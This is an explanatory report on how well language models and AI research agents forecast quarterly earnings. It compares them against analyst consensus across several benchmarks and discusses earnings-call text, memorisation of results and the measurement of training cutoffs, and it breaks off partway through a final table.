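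A forecast can become more like an analyst's and less accurate because actual earnings may fall outside the analysts' range. Suppose Alder's analysts forecast 1.90, 2.05 and 2.20 again, but the company closes another plant and reports GAAP EPS of 1.70. A model that picks up the closure in the MD&A and forecasts 1.75 is below every analyst but misses by 0.05, while a model that subtracts 0.05 from the 2.05 consensus is within the range but misses by 0.30. To beat the best analyst in such a quarter, a model has to forecast less than 1.90, which a model that stays near the consensus will rarely do.

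The models did not even reliably stay near the consensus. Although they were told to keep adjustments small, the anchored models stayed within the range of analysts' forecasts in only 59.5% of cases, and in the rest they moved the consensus past the most extreme analyst. Any adjustment does this when a company has only one analyst, but it takes a larger one when there are several. A model that made no adjustment would have stayed within the range every time, because the mean of a set of forecasts always lies within it. Some models habitually adjusted upwards and others downwards, which is why their average percentiles ranged from 29.5 to 75.3. In a typical quarter, the unadjusted consensus was probably the better forecast.

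### An increase in error that is too large

Wang and colleagues report that mean absolute error rose by 10.798. They did not scale the errors, so the unit should be dollars per share. Few companies earn that much per share in a quarter, and even fewer miss a forecast by that much.

The number is also hard to square with the prompt. An adjustment of at most 3 dollars can put the anchored forecast at most 3 dollars further from the result than the consensus was:

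anchored error ≤ consensus error + 3

The average anchored error is 10.798 larger than the average direct error, so

consensus error ≥ direct error + 7.798

At face value, the analysts' mean forecast missed reported EPS by at least $7.80 a quarter on average, and the models' direct forecasts were at least $7.80 closer. Yet even the strongest direct models were less accurate than the median analyst in most cases. Both can be true only if the analysts' mean had very large errors on a few filings and the direct forecasts largely avoided them.

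Ordinary outliers do not explain the increase. Analysts' errors have a long tail, but an error that is large relative to earnings can be small in dollars. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) gives the example of an analyst who forecast EPS of $1.63 for Olin Corporation, which reported −$0.01. The error was 164 times the size of the result but only $1.64. A few companies with EPS in the hundreds of dollars would not explain the increase either, because a surprising quarter at one of them would add about equally to the errors of the direct and anchored forecasts.

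A mismatch of units is a better explanation. Suppose a company that loses $2 a share merges every 500 shares into one, so the same loss becomes $1,000 a share. If the data adjust the old forecasts for this change but not the reported result, the consensus is −1,000 and the result is −2. With the direct prompt, a model can use the loss of about $2 in the MD&A and answer −2, but with the anchored prompt it cannot answer above −997. One such filing in every hundred would raise the average error by about $10 without affecting the other 99.

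The models may instead have ignored the three-dollar limit, for example by writing 50 for 50 cents, if the software did not enforce it. Wang and colleagues may also have scored the two prompts on somewhat different filings, because they discarded answers that lacked a required field. However, the increase was similar across the 13 models, which points to a shared cause in the data. The t-statistic of 9.41 implies a standard deviation between models of only about 4 dollars, and the increase would presumably have varied more if each model had broken the limit in its own way.

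The high t-statistic doesn't rule out distortion from a few bad records, because the calculation treats the 13 models as independent observations. They all forecast from the same filings and consensus, so a few bad records would push every model in the same direction. Median errors would show whether anchoring makes forecasts less accurate in a normal quarter. Until someone reports them, the drop in how often models beat the best analyst is the more reliable sign that anchoring reduced accuracy somewhat.

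### Research agents against professional reports

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorganChase tested deep-research agents from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Perplexity. These agents plan a task, search the web, read what they find and write a report. The researchers collected 100 analyst reports on 25 large US companies. Two research firms had published these reports before the companies released their results for the first two quarters of the 2025 financial year. The agents then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters, following each firm's format.

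The reports forecast earnings one to three years ahead, so the errors are not comparable with those for next-quarter EPS. Haque and colleagues scored them with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the result:

SMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / [(|forecast| + |actual|) / 2]

For Alder, the forecast of 1.99 scores 1.0% and the forecast of 2.60 scores 25.6%. No single case can score more than 200%, so one bad record cannot dominate the average the way it can when errors are measured in dollars.

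| EPS forecaster | Error, Firm A's format | Error, Firm B's format |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent | 39.06% | 34.61% |
| Gemini agent | 27.23% | 23.75% |
| Grok agent | 27.23% | 16.24% |
| Perplexity agent | 33.60% | 10.28% |
| The firm's own analysts | 27.64% | 3.66% |

Firm B's analysts were far more accurate on EPS than any agent. Two of the agents appear about as accurate as Firm A on EPS, but this is weak evidence because Firm A's error was 27.64% on EPS and 7.43% on net income. Those percentages should be similar, since a large company's share count usually changes slowly. The EPS comparison may mix GAAP with adjusted figures, or the EPS and net income averages may cover different companies. The net income errors look more believable, and the agents' ranged from 14.32% to 21.58%, about two to three times Firm A's.

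Firm B's analysts had a revenue error of 21.74%, six times their EPS error, although revenue is normally easier to forecast. Three of the four agents were closer on revenue. For the same companies and quarters, the Perplexity agent's EPS error was three times as large in Firm A's format as in Firm B's, perhaps because the two formats call for forecasts of different years.

The longer research process did not reliably improve EPS forecasts. Perplexity's sonar-pro, a model that searches the web without a full research plan, had an error of 20.79% in Firm A's format, lower than both Perplexity's agent and Firm A's analysts. OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search had a much higher error of 51.88%.

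Haque and colleagues attribute the agents' weaker forecasts to how the agents built them. Analysts built their forecasts up from individual products and quarters and adjusted for managers' guidance. For Apple, for example, the analysts forecast how many iPhones the company would sell and how much revenue those sales would bring in, while an agent assumed that iPhone sales would roughly hold steady and forecast only company totals. The agents' reports were also inconsistent. One assumed revenue growth of 8% a year, but the revenue table in another section implied 9.9%.

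The agents may have had an advantage, because they wrote their reports after the analysts had published theirs and sometimes after the company had announced its earnings. Haque and colleagues told them to use only sources from before the analysts' publication date, and nearly all the sources they cited met this limit. But an agent can read a page without citing it, and its underlying model may remember the actual earnings. Either would have helped the agents, so the analysts were probably more accurate.

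### Newer models on a cleaner test

Both studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Wang and colleagues' models are also small, and the agents ran on 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a similar task for 50 large US companies. Each model forecast GAAP EPS for a quarter using only information from before the quarter began. It received the latest four published quarters of revenue, net income and EPS, the EPS for the same quarter a year earlier, and management's commentary and guidance.

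Li and colleagues avoid the unit problem by putting the forecast and the result on the same share basis and dividing the error by the share price. The table covers the later of their two periods because the models recalled more of the results from the earlier one. Companies announced the results in the later period between July and October 2026 (April to September for Qwen3.8-27B).

| Forecaster | Average error, share of price | Within 5 cents or 10% of result | Right direction, year on year |
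|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.30% | 32% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.31% | 36% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.32% | 27% | 74% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 0.32% | 34% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (older model) | 0.36% | 24–29% | 64–69% |
| Same quarter last year | 0.42–0.45% | not given | not applicable |
| Always "increase" | not applicable | not applicable | 72–73% |

The newer models' errors were 27–33% smaller than those from repeating last year's figure and 11–16% smaller than the older model's, but they were still large. If a $100 share trades at 25 times annual earnings, the company earns about $1 a share per quarter, so an error of 0.30% of the price is 30 cents, or about 30% of earnings. About two-thirds of the forecasts missed by more than 10% (or 5 cents, for companies with small EPS). The direction scores are much higher than GPT-4's 60% on annual earnings, but most companies' earnings rose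 in this period, and only GPT-5.6-Sol did more than five points better than always predicting an increase.

The test was also easier than real forecasting. Li and colleagues excluded quarters with large, identifiable one-off items, including items that appeared only in the quarter the models had to forecast. A real forecaster cannot know in advance which quarters to leave out, and such items are a major reason GAAP EPS is hard to predict.

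Model size alone seems to matter little on this task. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model within the size range that Wang and colleagues tested, did about as well as the commercial GPT-5.6-Sol, while the older Qwen2.5-72B did worse despite having 72 billion parameters. The 13 open models may therefore have done poorly more because of their age, or the limited information they received, than because of their size.

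It is still unknown whether the strongest current models would beat analysts. Li and colleagues ran their models at the lowest reasoning setting and did not compare them with the analyst consensus. They tested the more advanced GPT-6-Astra on its knowledge of financial facts but not on earnings forecasts. Apart from live forecasts, no one seems to have published a test in which one of the strongest models of late 2026 had time to reason and its EPS forecasts were scored against the consensus for the same companies.

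## Do earnings calls and management's words improve the forecast?

Earnings calls improve the forecast a little. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) added the text of earnings calls to several hundred numerical inputs and cut the squared error of one-year forecasts by just under 3%. Models that read the transcript do only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a company will beat or miss the analyst consensus, probably because analysts heard the same call.

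### Reading a result and forecasting one

Suppose Alder publishes its fourth-quarter results in a press release on 12 February and holds an earnings call two hours later. The transcript will contain the quarter's EPS, and perhaps a remark that it was ahead of expectations. A model that uses this transcript to "predict" whether Alder beat the fourth-quarter consensus is reading a published result. It could be right almost every time and still be useless to an investor who has the press release. Using the transcript to predict the first-quarter result, which Alder will publish in May, is forecasting.

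The same applies to the MD&A, which usually appears after the results. A benchmark that splits its data by date into training and test sets can still include outcomes that were already known when the call began. *When Does "Post-Call" Begin?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for share-return benchmarks that suits earnings equally well. Under this rule, a benchmark must state when the model's input was complete and use an outcome that starts after that. Task names can also mislead. The "earnings call surprise prediction" task in *Trajectory-Aware Retrieval Agents for Temporal Decision-Making* (Wang, Shen and Niu, 2026) has the share-price reaction as its target.

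Even for a true forecast, the call can contain information about the next result that the last set of accounts could not. By the time of the call on 12 February, almost half of Alder's first quarter is over, and its managers know how January went.

### A benchmark in which 85% of the answers are "beat"

*FinCall-Surprise* tests how well models can use an earnings call to predict whether the company's next quarterly EPS, due about three months later, will beat or miss the consensus. It covers 2,688 calls from 2019 to 2021 by US companies worth more than $1 billion. Each call includes a transcript averaging about 8,600 words, an audio recording of about an hour and a slide deck of about 27 pages.

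The consensus is the mean of the forecasts that analysts issued in the month after the call, so they had time to react to it. The researchers then divided the surprise by the standard deviation of those forecasts, which measures how much analysts disagreed:

standardised surprise = (reported EPS − mean forecast) / standard deviation of forecasts

A value of 0.5 or more counts as a beat and −0.5 or less as a miss. The researchers dropped everything in between. Alder's forecasts of 1.90, 2.05 and 2.20 have a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so a result of 2.01 gives −0.27 and the researchers would drop Alder. A result of 1.95 gives −0.67, a miss. Dropping the middle cases makes the test a little artificial, as the exclusions in FinCutBench do.

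Beats made up 79% of the cases in 2019, 86% in 2020 and 89% in 2021, or 85% overall. The researchers tested 26 models. In *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (November 2026), Liu, Huang and Yang reran the transcript version with two newer systems, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Both return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They also tried a much simpler method. They used FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, to rate each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and predicted a beat whenever the average tone was positive.

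| Forecaster | Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "beat" | none | 85% | 50% |
| FinBERT tone | transcript | 84% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) | audio | 84% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | transcript and slides | 82% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5 (14 billion) | transcript | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-oss (20 billion) | transcript | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | transcript and slides | 69% | 55% |
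| Jev | transcript | 67% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | transcript and slides | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | transcript | 62% | 54% |

None of the 26 original models was as accurate as always answering "beat", either overall or in any single year. Fifteen of them were right more than 70% of the time, which would look impressive without the base rate for comparison.

### How one repeated answer can look like skill

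With 85% beats, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a model treats the beats:

accuracy = 0.85 × share of beats caught + 0.15 × share of misses caught

The Qwen-2.5 audio model must have predicted a beat for nearly every call, because its accuracy was 84% but its balanced accuracy was 50%. Such a model also appears to improve when beats become more common. The accuracy of the Qwen-2.5 model that read only transcripts rose from 78% in 2019 to 84% in 2021, while its balanced accuracy stayed at about 50%.

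GPT-5 has one of the lower accuracies in the table and the highest balanced accuracy. Writing b for the share of beats it caught and m for the share of misses,

0.85b + 0.15m = 0.62 and (b + m) / 2 = 0.58

which gives b ≈ 0.64 and m ≈ 0.52. GPT-5 was thus willing to predict misses, and it caught about half of them. It also raised many false alarms. When it predicted a miss, the company missed about 20% of the time, compared with 15% for all companies in the sample. A predicted beat came true about 88% of the time, compared with 85%. There is some signal here, but an investor could do little with it.

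These scores make it hard to judge whether slides and audio help. The researchers suggested they might, because Qwen-2.5's accuracy rose from 80% with the transcript to 82% with slides and 84% with audio. But its balanced accuracy was 50% in all three cases, so the gains came from answering "beat" more often. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 78% with the transcript to 58% with slides, while its balanced accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. The comparisons also used different models of different sizes, and those that took slides saw only three, chosen at random. Measuring what slides add would require running the same model with and without them.

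Two of the four models adapted to finance were right only 12% and 10% of the time, worse than always answering "miss". They leaned towards "miss", often ignored the required answer format and sometimes produced no meaningful sentences. The researchers marked uninterpretable answers wrong.

### Good at judging tone, poor at predicting surprises

Liu and colleagues also used the probabilities from Jev and GPT-6 Luna to check whether the models at least ranked beats above misses. The area under the curve (AUC) was 56.3% for Jev and 56.4% for GPT-6 Luna, where 50% is random guessing. In a sample this large, an AUC this far above 50% is probably not luck. But FinBERT's average tone reached 56.1%, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The calls also date from 2019 to 2021, so the newer models' training data may have included the results, which Liu and colleagues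 could not rule out.

The problem was not comprehension, since in the same study Jev correctly classified the sentiment of 92% of financial news sentences and GPT-6 Luna 96%. But knowing that a call sounded optimistic is not enough to tell whether the analysts' forecasts are too low.

The original prompt blurred this distinction by listing "upbeat guidance, new partnerships, successful product launches" as signs of a positive surprise. Analysts also hear such news and raise their forecasts, so the company needs higher earnings to beat them. A model that follows these instructions is mostly judging whether the news is good.

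Several of the sample answers that the researchers published concern a call about Bristol-Myers Squibb's purchase of the drug company Celgene, which was not a results call. The models that gave a usable answer predicted a beat, citing the combined company's pipeline and six upcoming product launches. One predicted a beat even though it had written in its reasoning that the transcript contained no EPS figures. Liu and colleagues instead directed their models to guidance, demand and costs, but the newer models still did no better than the tone score.

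These results apply to prompted models. In *Forecasting Earnings Surprises from Conference Call Transcripts*, Koval, Andrews and Yan (2023) instead trained a model on past calls and their outcomes. They report forecasting future surprises from the text alone "with reasonable accuracy."

### What the words add to the numbers

The studies above compare models with analysts. Older research tests whether text improves a forecast that otherwise uses only numbers. *The Information Content of Forward-Looking Statements in Corporate Filings* (Li, 2010) examined what managers wrote about the future in the MD&A sections of 10-K and 10-Q filings. Li used a naive Bayesian classifier, which learns from labelled sentences how often each word appears in each category and uses those frequencies to label new sentences. Companies that were doing well wrote more positively, so tone partly reflects information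 already in the accounts. But a more positive tone was still associated with higher future earnings after Li controlled for other factors that predict them. According to *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026), an earlier study by Li linked the readability of annual reports to performance and to earnings persistence, the degree to which this year's earnings carry over into the next.

Persistence is also a way to see how words might change the meaning of a number. A simple forecasting equation is

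EPS next year = a + b × EPS this year

where b is the persistence. A model that sees only numbers tends to give similar companies the same b. If the MD&A explains that Alder's charge for closing a plant will not recur, a sensible forecast starts from the street EPS of 2.31, not the GAAP figure of 2.01. If the 2.01 had instead included a gain of 0.30 from selling a building, the sensible starting point would be 1.71. Two companies can report the same 2.01 and deserve very different forecasts.

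Kim and Nikolaev, two of the three researchers behind the withdrawn GPT-4 study, tested this idea in *Context-Based Interpretation of Financial Information* (2024). Their deep-learning method lets a company's narrative change the weight given to its numbers. A working-paper version reported that earnings were more informative about a company's future when the model took the surrounding text into account, and that this context had become more important over time. This counts as forecasting because the target falls after the period the text describes.

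### A test on 35,000 calls

Matera provides the clearest recent measure of how much earnings calls improve the forecast. The study covers 35,203 calls about annual results, from 5,370 US companies, and forecasts earnings one, two and three years ahead. The 446 numerical inputs include the financial statements, market data, the latest earnings surprise and the share price's reaction to it. Matera used a version of FinBERT to turn the managers' prepared remarks, about 3,000 words per call, into 768 more numbers, then trained a model made of many decision trees on the oldest 70% of the data and used it to make forecasts for the newest 30%.

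To keep earnings results from leaking into the forecasts, Matera chose a FinBERT model whose training data ended before the test period and masked every figure and date in the transcripts. The masked transcripts could show that managers expected growth, but not that they expected 5%.

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. The last two columns show how much smaller the model's mean squared error was than that of the analysts' median forecast in the 15 days after the call.

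| Years ahead | R², numbers only | R², numbers and call | Error reduction against analysts, numbers only | Error reduction against analysts, numbers and call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.59% | 55.81% | 5.75% | 8.38% |
| 2 | 38.02% | 38.80% | 26.42% | 27.50% |
| 3 | 33.26% | 35.35% | 29.59% | 31.64% |

Adding the text improved the forecasts slightly at every horizon. At one year, unexplained variation fell from 45.41% to 44.19%, a 2.7% reduction in squared error, which would shrink a typical error of 40 cents by about half a cent. Matera also reports reductions of 7–9%, but these include a statistical adjustment for the extra noise from 768 more inputs. That adjustment is suitable for testing whether the text contains any information, which it clearly does. The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone using the forecasts, because the forecasts still contain that noise.

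In Matera, the model's advantage over analysts grows from 8% to about 32% at longer horizons, but nearly all of that growth comes from the numbers alone. Adding the call contributes 2.6 percentage points at one year, 1.1 at two and 2.1 at three, which doesn't support Matera's conclusion that text becomes increasingly valuable at longer horizons. A simpler explanation is that analysts are too optimistic about the distant future. In the same data, their average forecast exceeded the average result by about 0.8% of the share price at one year and 1.8% at three. A model trained on past results can learn to correct for that without any text.

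The high R² values also need to be read with caution. The machine-learning study by Chen, Cho and colleagues, which used thousands of tagged items, explained no more than 8% of the variation in the size of one-year earnings changes. Matera's summary statistics suggest a reason for the gap. The median change in earnings was 3.76% of the share price after one year, 4.22% after two and 4.70% after three. If the typical company traded at 20 times earnings, it would earn 5% of its share price, so its profit would have risen by about three-quarters in one year and then barely grown. One possible cause is that the starting figure covers a single quarter while the later ones cover full years. In that case the model was largely predicting the level of annual earnings, which is much easier than predicting growth. The comparison with and without text would still be fair, because both versions had the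 same target, but it would be weaker evidence on whether calls reveal a coming rise or fall.

### Why the gain is small

Guidance ought to be the most useful part of a call, since managers have already seen part of the next quarter. Matera masked every number, which removed the most precise guidance, so the test may understate how much a call helps. Management's words should also help with loss-making companies, although this gain is expected rather than measured. GPT-4 predicted these companies' earnings poorly from the accounts alone, and their next loss often depends on spending plans that managers describe but the accounts do not yet show.

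However, managers choose their words, and they rarely sound negative. Ma and colleagues used a language model to label 8,610 answers that managers gave on the earnings calls of large US companies. It rated 48.6% positive, 48.2% neutral and only 2.5% negative. If almost nobody sounds negative, tone can't separate the companies heading for trouble from the rest. A model may also use a transcript mainly to identify the company, as *Same Company, Same Signal* (2025) found in tests on share-price volatility.

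The length of earnings calls also makes forecasting harder. The few sentences that bear on next quarter's profit sit among thousands of words about strategy, products and the quarter just ended. In *FinCall-Surprise*, about a fifth of the transcripts were too long for the smallest models, so the researchers had an older model summarise parts of them, which could easily remove a detail about costs or tax. Matera averaged the text of each call into a single set of numbers, which can dilute one important sentence. EDINET-Bench found with Japanese annual reports that more text is not always better, even when it fits within the model's input limit.

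The consensus forecast is probably the largest obstacle to predicting earnings surprises from calls. If Alder's managers say that a new contract will add 10 cents to next quarter's EPS, a model that reads the call can include the gain in its forecast, unlike a model that uses only the accounts. But by the next day analysts have added the 10 cents to their own forecasts, so the call improves the earnings forecast without helping to predict the surprise. To predict a beat or a miss, a model has to find something in the call that analysts overlooked or misjudged.

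Talk of risk may be one such thing. Matera had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rewrite each set of prepared remarks to stress one feature, such as optimism or uncertainty, while keeping the facts the same. A second copy of the model checked the rewrites, and Matera then ran the forecasting models on the new text. Stressing uncertainty lowered the predicted earnings by 0.41% of the share price, but lowered the predicted analyst forecast by only 0.09%. On a $30 share, that is about 12 cents against 3 cents. This suggests that analysts give too little weight to managers' talk of risk.

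The experiment doesn't show that cautious words cause lower earnings, since the model learned from real calls, in which managers presumably talk about risk because they see some. Several of the other estimates look unreliable because they repeat. The same value, 25.76 hundredths of a percent, appears as the effect on earnings of both confidence and optimism, and two more values appear under both guidance and global focus. The uncertainty figures don't have this problem, so they are the best lead for finding information that the consensus has missed in calls.

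## Could the model already know the result?

A model often could already know the result for large companies and recent years. Li and colleagues, who ran the FinCutBench forecasts for 2026, also asked their models for quarterly EPS without showing them any accounts. Given only the company and the quarter, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came within 5 cents or 10% of the reported figure 87% of the time, for results published before its knowledge started to become sparser. A test that asks this model to forecast those quarters may be measuring memory. Most of the tests described so far used past periods, so they may have the same problem.

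### How a later result gets into a forecast

Suppose a researcher asks in 2025 whether GPT-4o could have forecast Apple's revenue for the 2021 financial year. The forecast date is November 2020, so the prompt includes only the figures investors had then, which were revenue of $265.6 billion in 2018, $260.2 billion in 2019 and $274.5 billion in 2020. Growth at the 2020 rate would bring revenue to about $290 billion in 2021. Apple actually reported $365.8 billion, a third more than in 2020.

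GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, two years after Apple reported its 2021 revenue of $365.8 billion. News sites and investment blogs repeated the figure, and OpenAI trained the model on text of this kind. Training makes the model more likely to produce 365.8 after words like "Apple's 2021 revenue was". The researcher's prompt mentions Apple and asks for 2021 revenue, so it probably has a similar effect. The three figures in the prompt pull the answer towards $290 billion, while the stored figure pulls it towards $366 billion. An answer of $366 billion would reveal the leak, but an answer of $310 billion could be either a bold forecast or a partly remembered result, and a reader can't tell which from the output alone.

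Articles from late 2021 presumably described a year of very strong growth, and a model trained on them is more likely to answer "increase" even if it has not stored the earnings figure.

Knowledge of the wider economy can leak too, including into forecasts for companies the model has never heard of. For example, a model trained in 2023 has read that many households bought new electronics during the pandemic. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing, which a reader at the time might have called optimistic but a model whose training data include the 2008 crash may call negative. Just knowing the year can help a lot with direction forecasts. In 1972, earnings probably rose at about 73% of companies, so a model that recognised the year could have done well by always answering "increase".

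The model can also get the result from sources other than its memory. For example, an agent with web access may search for Apple's outlook as of November 2020 and open a page published that month but later updated with a table of 2021 figures. A filter on publication dates would let the page through.

Company databases can also leak later information, because companies revise old accounts. Suppose Alder reports sales of $440 million and a year later sells a division that brought in $60 million of that. Its next annual report may then exclude the division from the earlier year's sales and show them as $380 million. If the database keeps only the latest version, a model asked to forecast from a date before the sale receives a figure that didn't exist yet. Share splits cause the same problem with EPS.

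Finally, the researcher's choices can inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 1,000 past cases and each prompt is really 55% accurate. By chance, the scores would vary around 55% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would score about 58% if their errors were independent. Prompts for the same task share many errors, so the gain from luck is smaller. But if the model has memorised some of the results, the search also favours the prompts that draw most on them. Choosing between models has the same effect, because a newer model's training data usually covers more of the test period.

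### Which companies and years models remember best

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured recall by asking GPT-4o, at temperature 0, for a value on a given date with no other information. Its figures for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points from 1990 to September 2023, compared with 0.26 points after its training cutoff. Shown only the front-page headlines of the *Wall Street Journal* for one day, it named the right year 98% of the time and the exact date 47% of the time, which suggests it had also memorized much of what happened next.

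For individual companies, they tested month-end share prices instead of earnings. They sorted companies into five groups by market value and drew 50 from each group every year.

| Company size | Average price error, 2014 to September 2023 | Average price error, October 2023 to December 2024 | Right direction on previous month, before | Right direction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 15% | 98% | 49% | 30% |
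| Middle fifth | 6% | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Largest fifth | 3% | 27% | 80% | 46% |

GPT-4o recalled large companies much better than small ones, and recent prices better than old ones. From 1990 on, its error for the largest companies was 11%. It declined to answer in about half the cases or more after its knowledge cutoff, but almost never in the decade before.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the test with the two previous months' prices in the prompt, and errors fell sharply. They think the added context helps the model recall more of what it has stored. This is doubtful for the size groups, because with those prices in the prompt the model got the direction right 72–76% of the time even after the cutoff. Nobody can forecast monthly share prices that well, so something other than memory, perhaps the scoring, probably raised those figures.

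Revenue is a closer match to earnings. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions of the form "What was the revenue of this company in this financial year?", covering 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the actual figure. Meta's Llama-3-70B was right for 54% of companies in 2017 and 6% in 1995. All four main models were more accurate for later years, particularly after 1995, when the SEC began to put filings online.

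Company size mattered for recall as well. GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly were about 2.5 times as high for a company with ten times the market value. If the model had a 30% chance of recalling the revenue of a $1 billion company, it would have about a 52% chance for a comparable $10 billion company. Recall was also slightly better for companies whose annual reports were easier to read.

The 10% margin somewhat overstates how well the models recall revenue. Revenue usually changes slowly, so a model that has memorized one year's figure can often come within 10% of the next year's. But the pattern by year and size also held with a 5% margin.

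All the models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020, and Shah and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that text about a result keeps accumulating for years, and training ended before much of the text about the 2021 and 2022 results had appeared. If so, a model's memory of company results starts to weaken well before its stated cutoff.

The models recalled revenue better for large companies than for small ones, but they were also more likely to give a wrong figure for large companies, because they were more likely to give any figure at all. Incorrect recall contaminates a backtest too, since it can pull a sensible forecast away from what the accounts support.

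These patterns suggest which earnings studies are most likely to be affected by memory. Haque and colleagues tested 25 large companies in 2025, and FinCutBench covers 50 large companies in 2025 and 2026. Models recall results like these best, if their training data reach that far. Kim and colleagues' sample goes back to 1968 and includes thousands of small companies. GPT-4 did worse on the small ones, which fits with memory but also with their earnings being harder to predict. However, its accuracy fell by about five points over the decades, while recall of company figures rises steeply over the same period. If the accuracy had come mostly from memory, it should have risen too. The decline is probably the study's best indirect evidence against memorisation, apart from its removal of names and dates, which has its own problems.

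### Finding the month when knowledge runs out

To avoid testing a model on results it may remember, a tester needs to know the model's knowledge cutoff. Some developers don't publish a cutoff date, and those that do define it in different ways. FinCutBench estimates the date from the model's answers.

It contains 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market and half in English about the US market. They are split equally among four categories: the economy and government policy, industries and supply chains, the path of the overall market, and price moves of individual shares and funds. One question for August 2024 asks on which trading day that month the S&P 500 had its lowest close. Li and colleagues assigned each question to the month in which its answer became public, so a question about July's inflation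 figure belongs to August.

Software generated 130 of each month's questions from economic and market data. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the other 70 from brokers' research reports, and a separate run of the model checked them without seeing the first run's reasoning. Three human experts reviewed a sample of 126 of these, and at least two experts approved each one. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The models had no web access and answered each question three times.

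The estimate of the date then takes four steps:

1. Test whether accuracy declines at all. The test tries every way of dividing the months into earlier and later ones, and in at least one of them the earlier accuracy must be significantly above both 25% and the later accuracy. A correction for the number of comparisons keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%.
2. Fit a line that starts flat at a high level, slopes down and ends flat at a low level. Every possible pair of bend points is tried, and the pair with the smallest squared error wins.
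3. Repeat the fit with a longer minimum for the low stretch. If either bend point moves by more than a month, add six earlier months and start again.
4. Redraw the questions at random 1,000 times and rerun everything, to see how much the date moves.

If S is the last month at the high level and B the first month at the low level, the fitted accuracy in month t between them is

accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

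Li and colleagues call B the FinCut Boundary. For Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-5.5, S is October 2025 and B is June 2026, so the model's knowledge declines over eight months rather than stopping on a single date. If its high level were 50% and its low level 30%, the fitted accuracy for February 2026, halfway between S and B, would be 40%.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
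| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months later |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months later |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | none |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | none |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | none |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none published | March 2026 | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none published | June 2026 | unknown |

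The two OpenAI models could answer questions about facts that became public after their stated cutoffs. The four-month gap for GPT-5.6-Sol is uncertain, because most of the redrawn samples put its boundary between March and June. GPT-6-Astra's date barely moved between samples, and OpenAI discloses that some of its training data date from as late as August 2026. Even where the stated and estimated dates agree, the training data may run later. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude-Haiku-4.5's reliable knowledge but July 2025 as the end of its training data, so a test on results from the spring of 2025 could still include some that the model has seen.

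The boundary is an average over different kinds of fact. For Claude-Haiku-5.5, knowledge of market movements reached its lowest level in March 2026, and knowledge of the economy and policy did so in about August. None of the four categories is specific to company earnings, so a model's knowledge of EPS may end before or after the overall boundary.

Asking a model whether it knows a result is a poor substitute for this measurement. Li and colleagues reran the questions for January to September 2026 with a fifth option, "I don't know". GPT-6-Astra chose it 96% of the time, and almost all of its few other answers were right. When it had to pick one of the four original options, it was right 54% of the time, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. A model that answers "I don't know" may still have stored enough about a result to bias a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that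 a recall test can only show the minimum a model has memorized, since another wording might bring out more.

### Recall fell much further than the forecasts did

The earnings part of FinCutBench compares results that companies published before S with results they published after B. It tests GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, with Qwen2.5-72B as a control. The control came out in 2024, so it can't have memorized results from 2025 or 2026, and any change in its scores reflects how hard the questions are. In the recall test, the models received the company name and the quarter and had to give GAAP EPS to within 5 cents or 10%, whichever was larger.

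| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Fall beyond the control's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87% | 31% | 47 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 52% | 25% | 16 points |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 40% | 30% | 1 point |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% | 3 points |

Only the falls for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna were statistically significant. The control also fell, from 11–14% to 4–7%, which is roughly what one would get by guessing from a general idea of each company.

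In the forecasting test, the same models received accounts and guidance from before the quarter began and forecast the same results. If their earlier forecasts had relied on memory, the two models that lost most of their recall should also have lost most of their forecasting accuracy. The share of forecasts with the correct year-on-year direction fell for all four, but it fell further for the control.

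| Model | Direction right, before and after | Control on the same quarters | Always "increase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88% and 80% | 88% and 64% | 77% and 72% |
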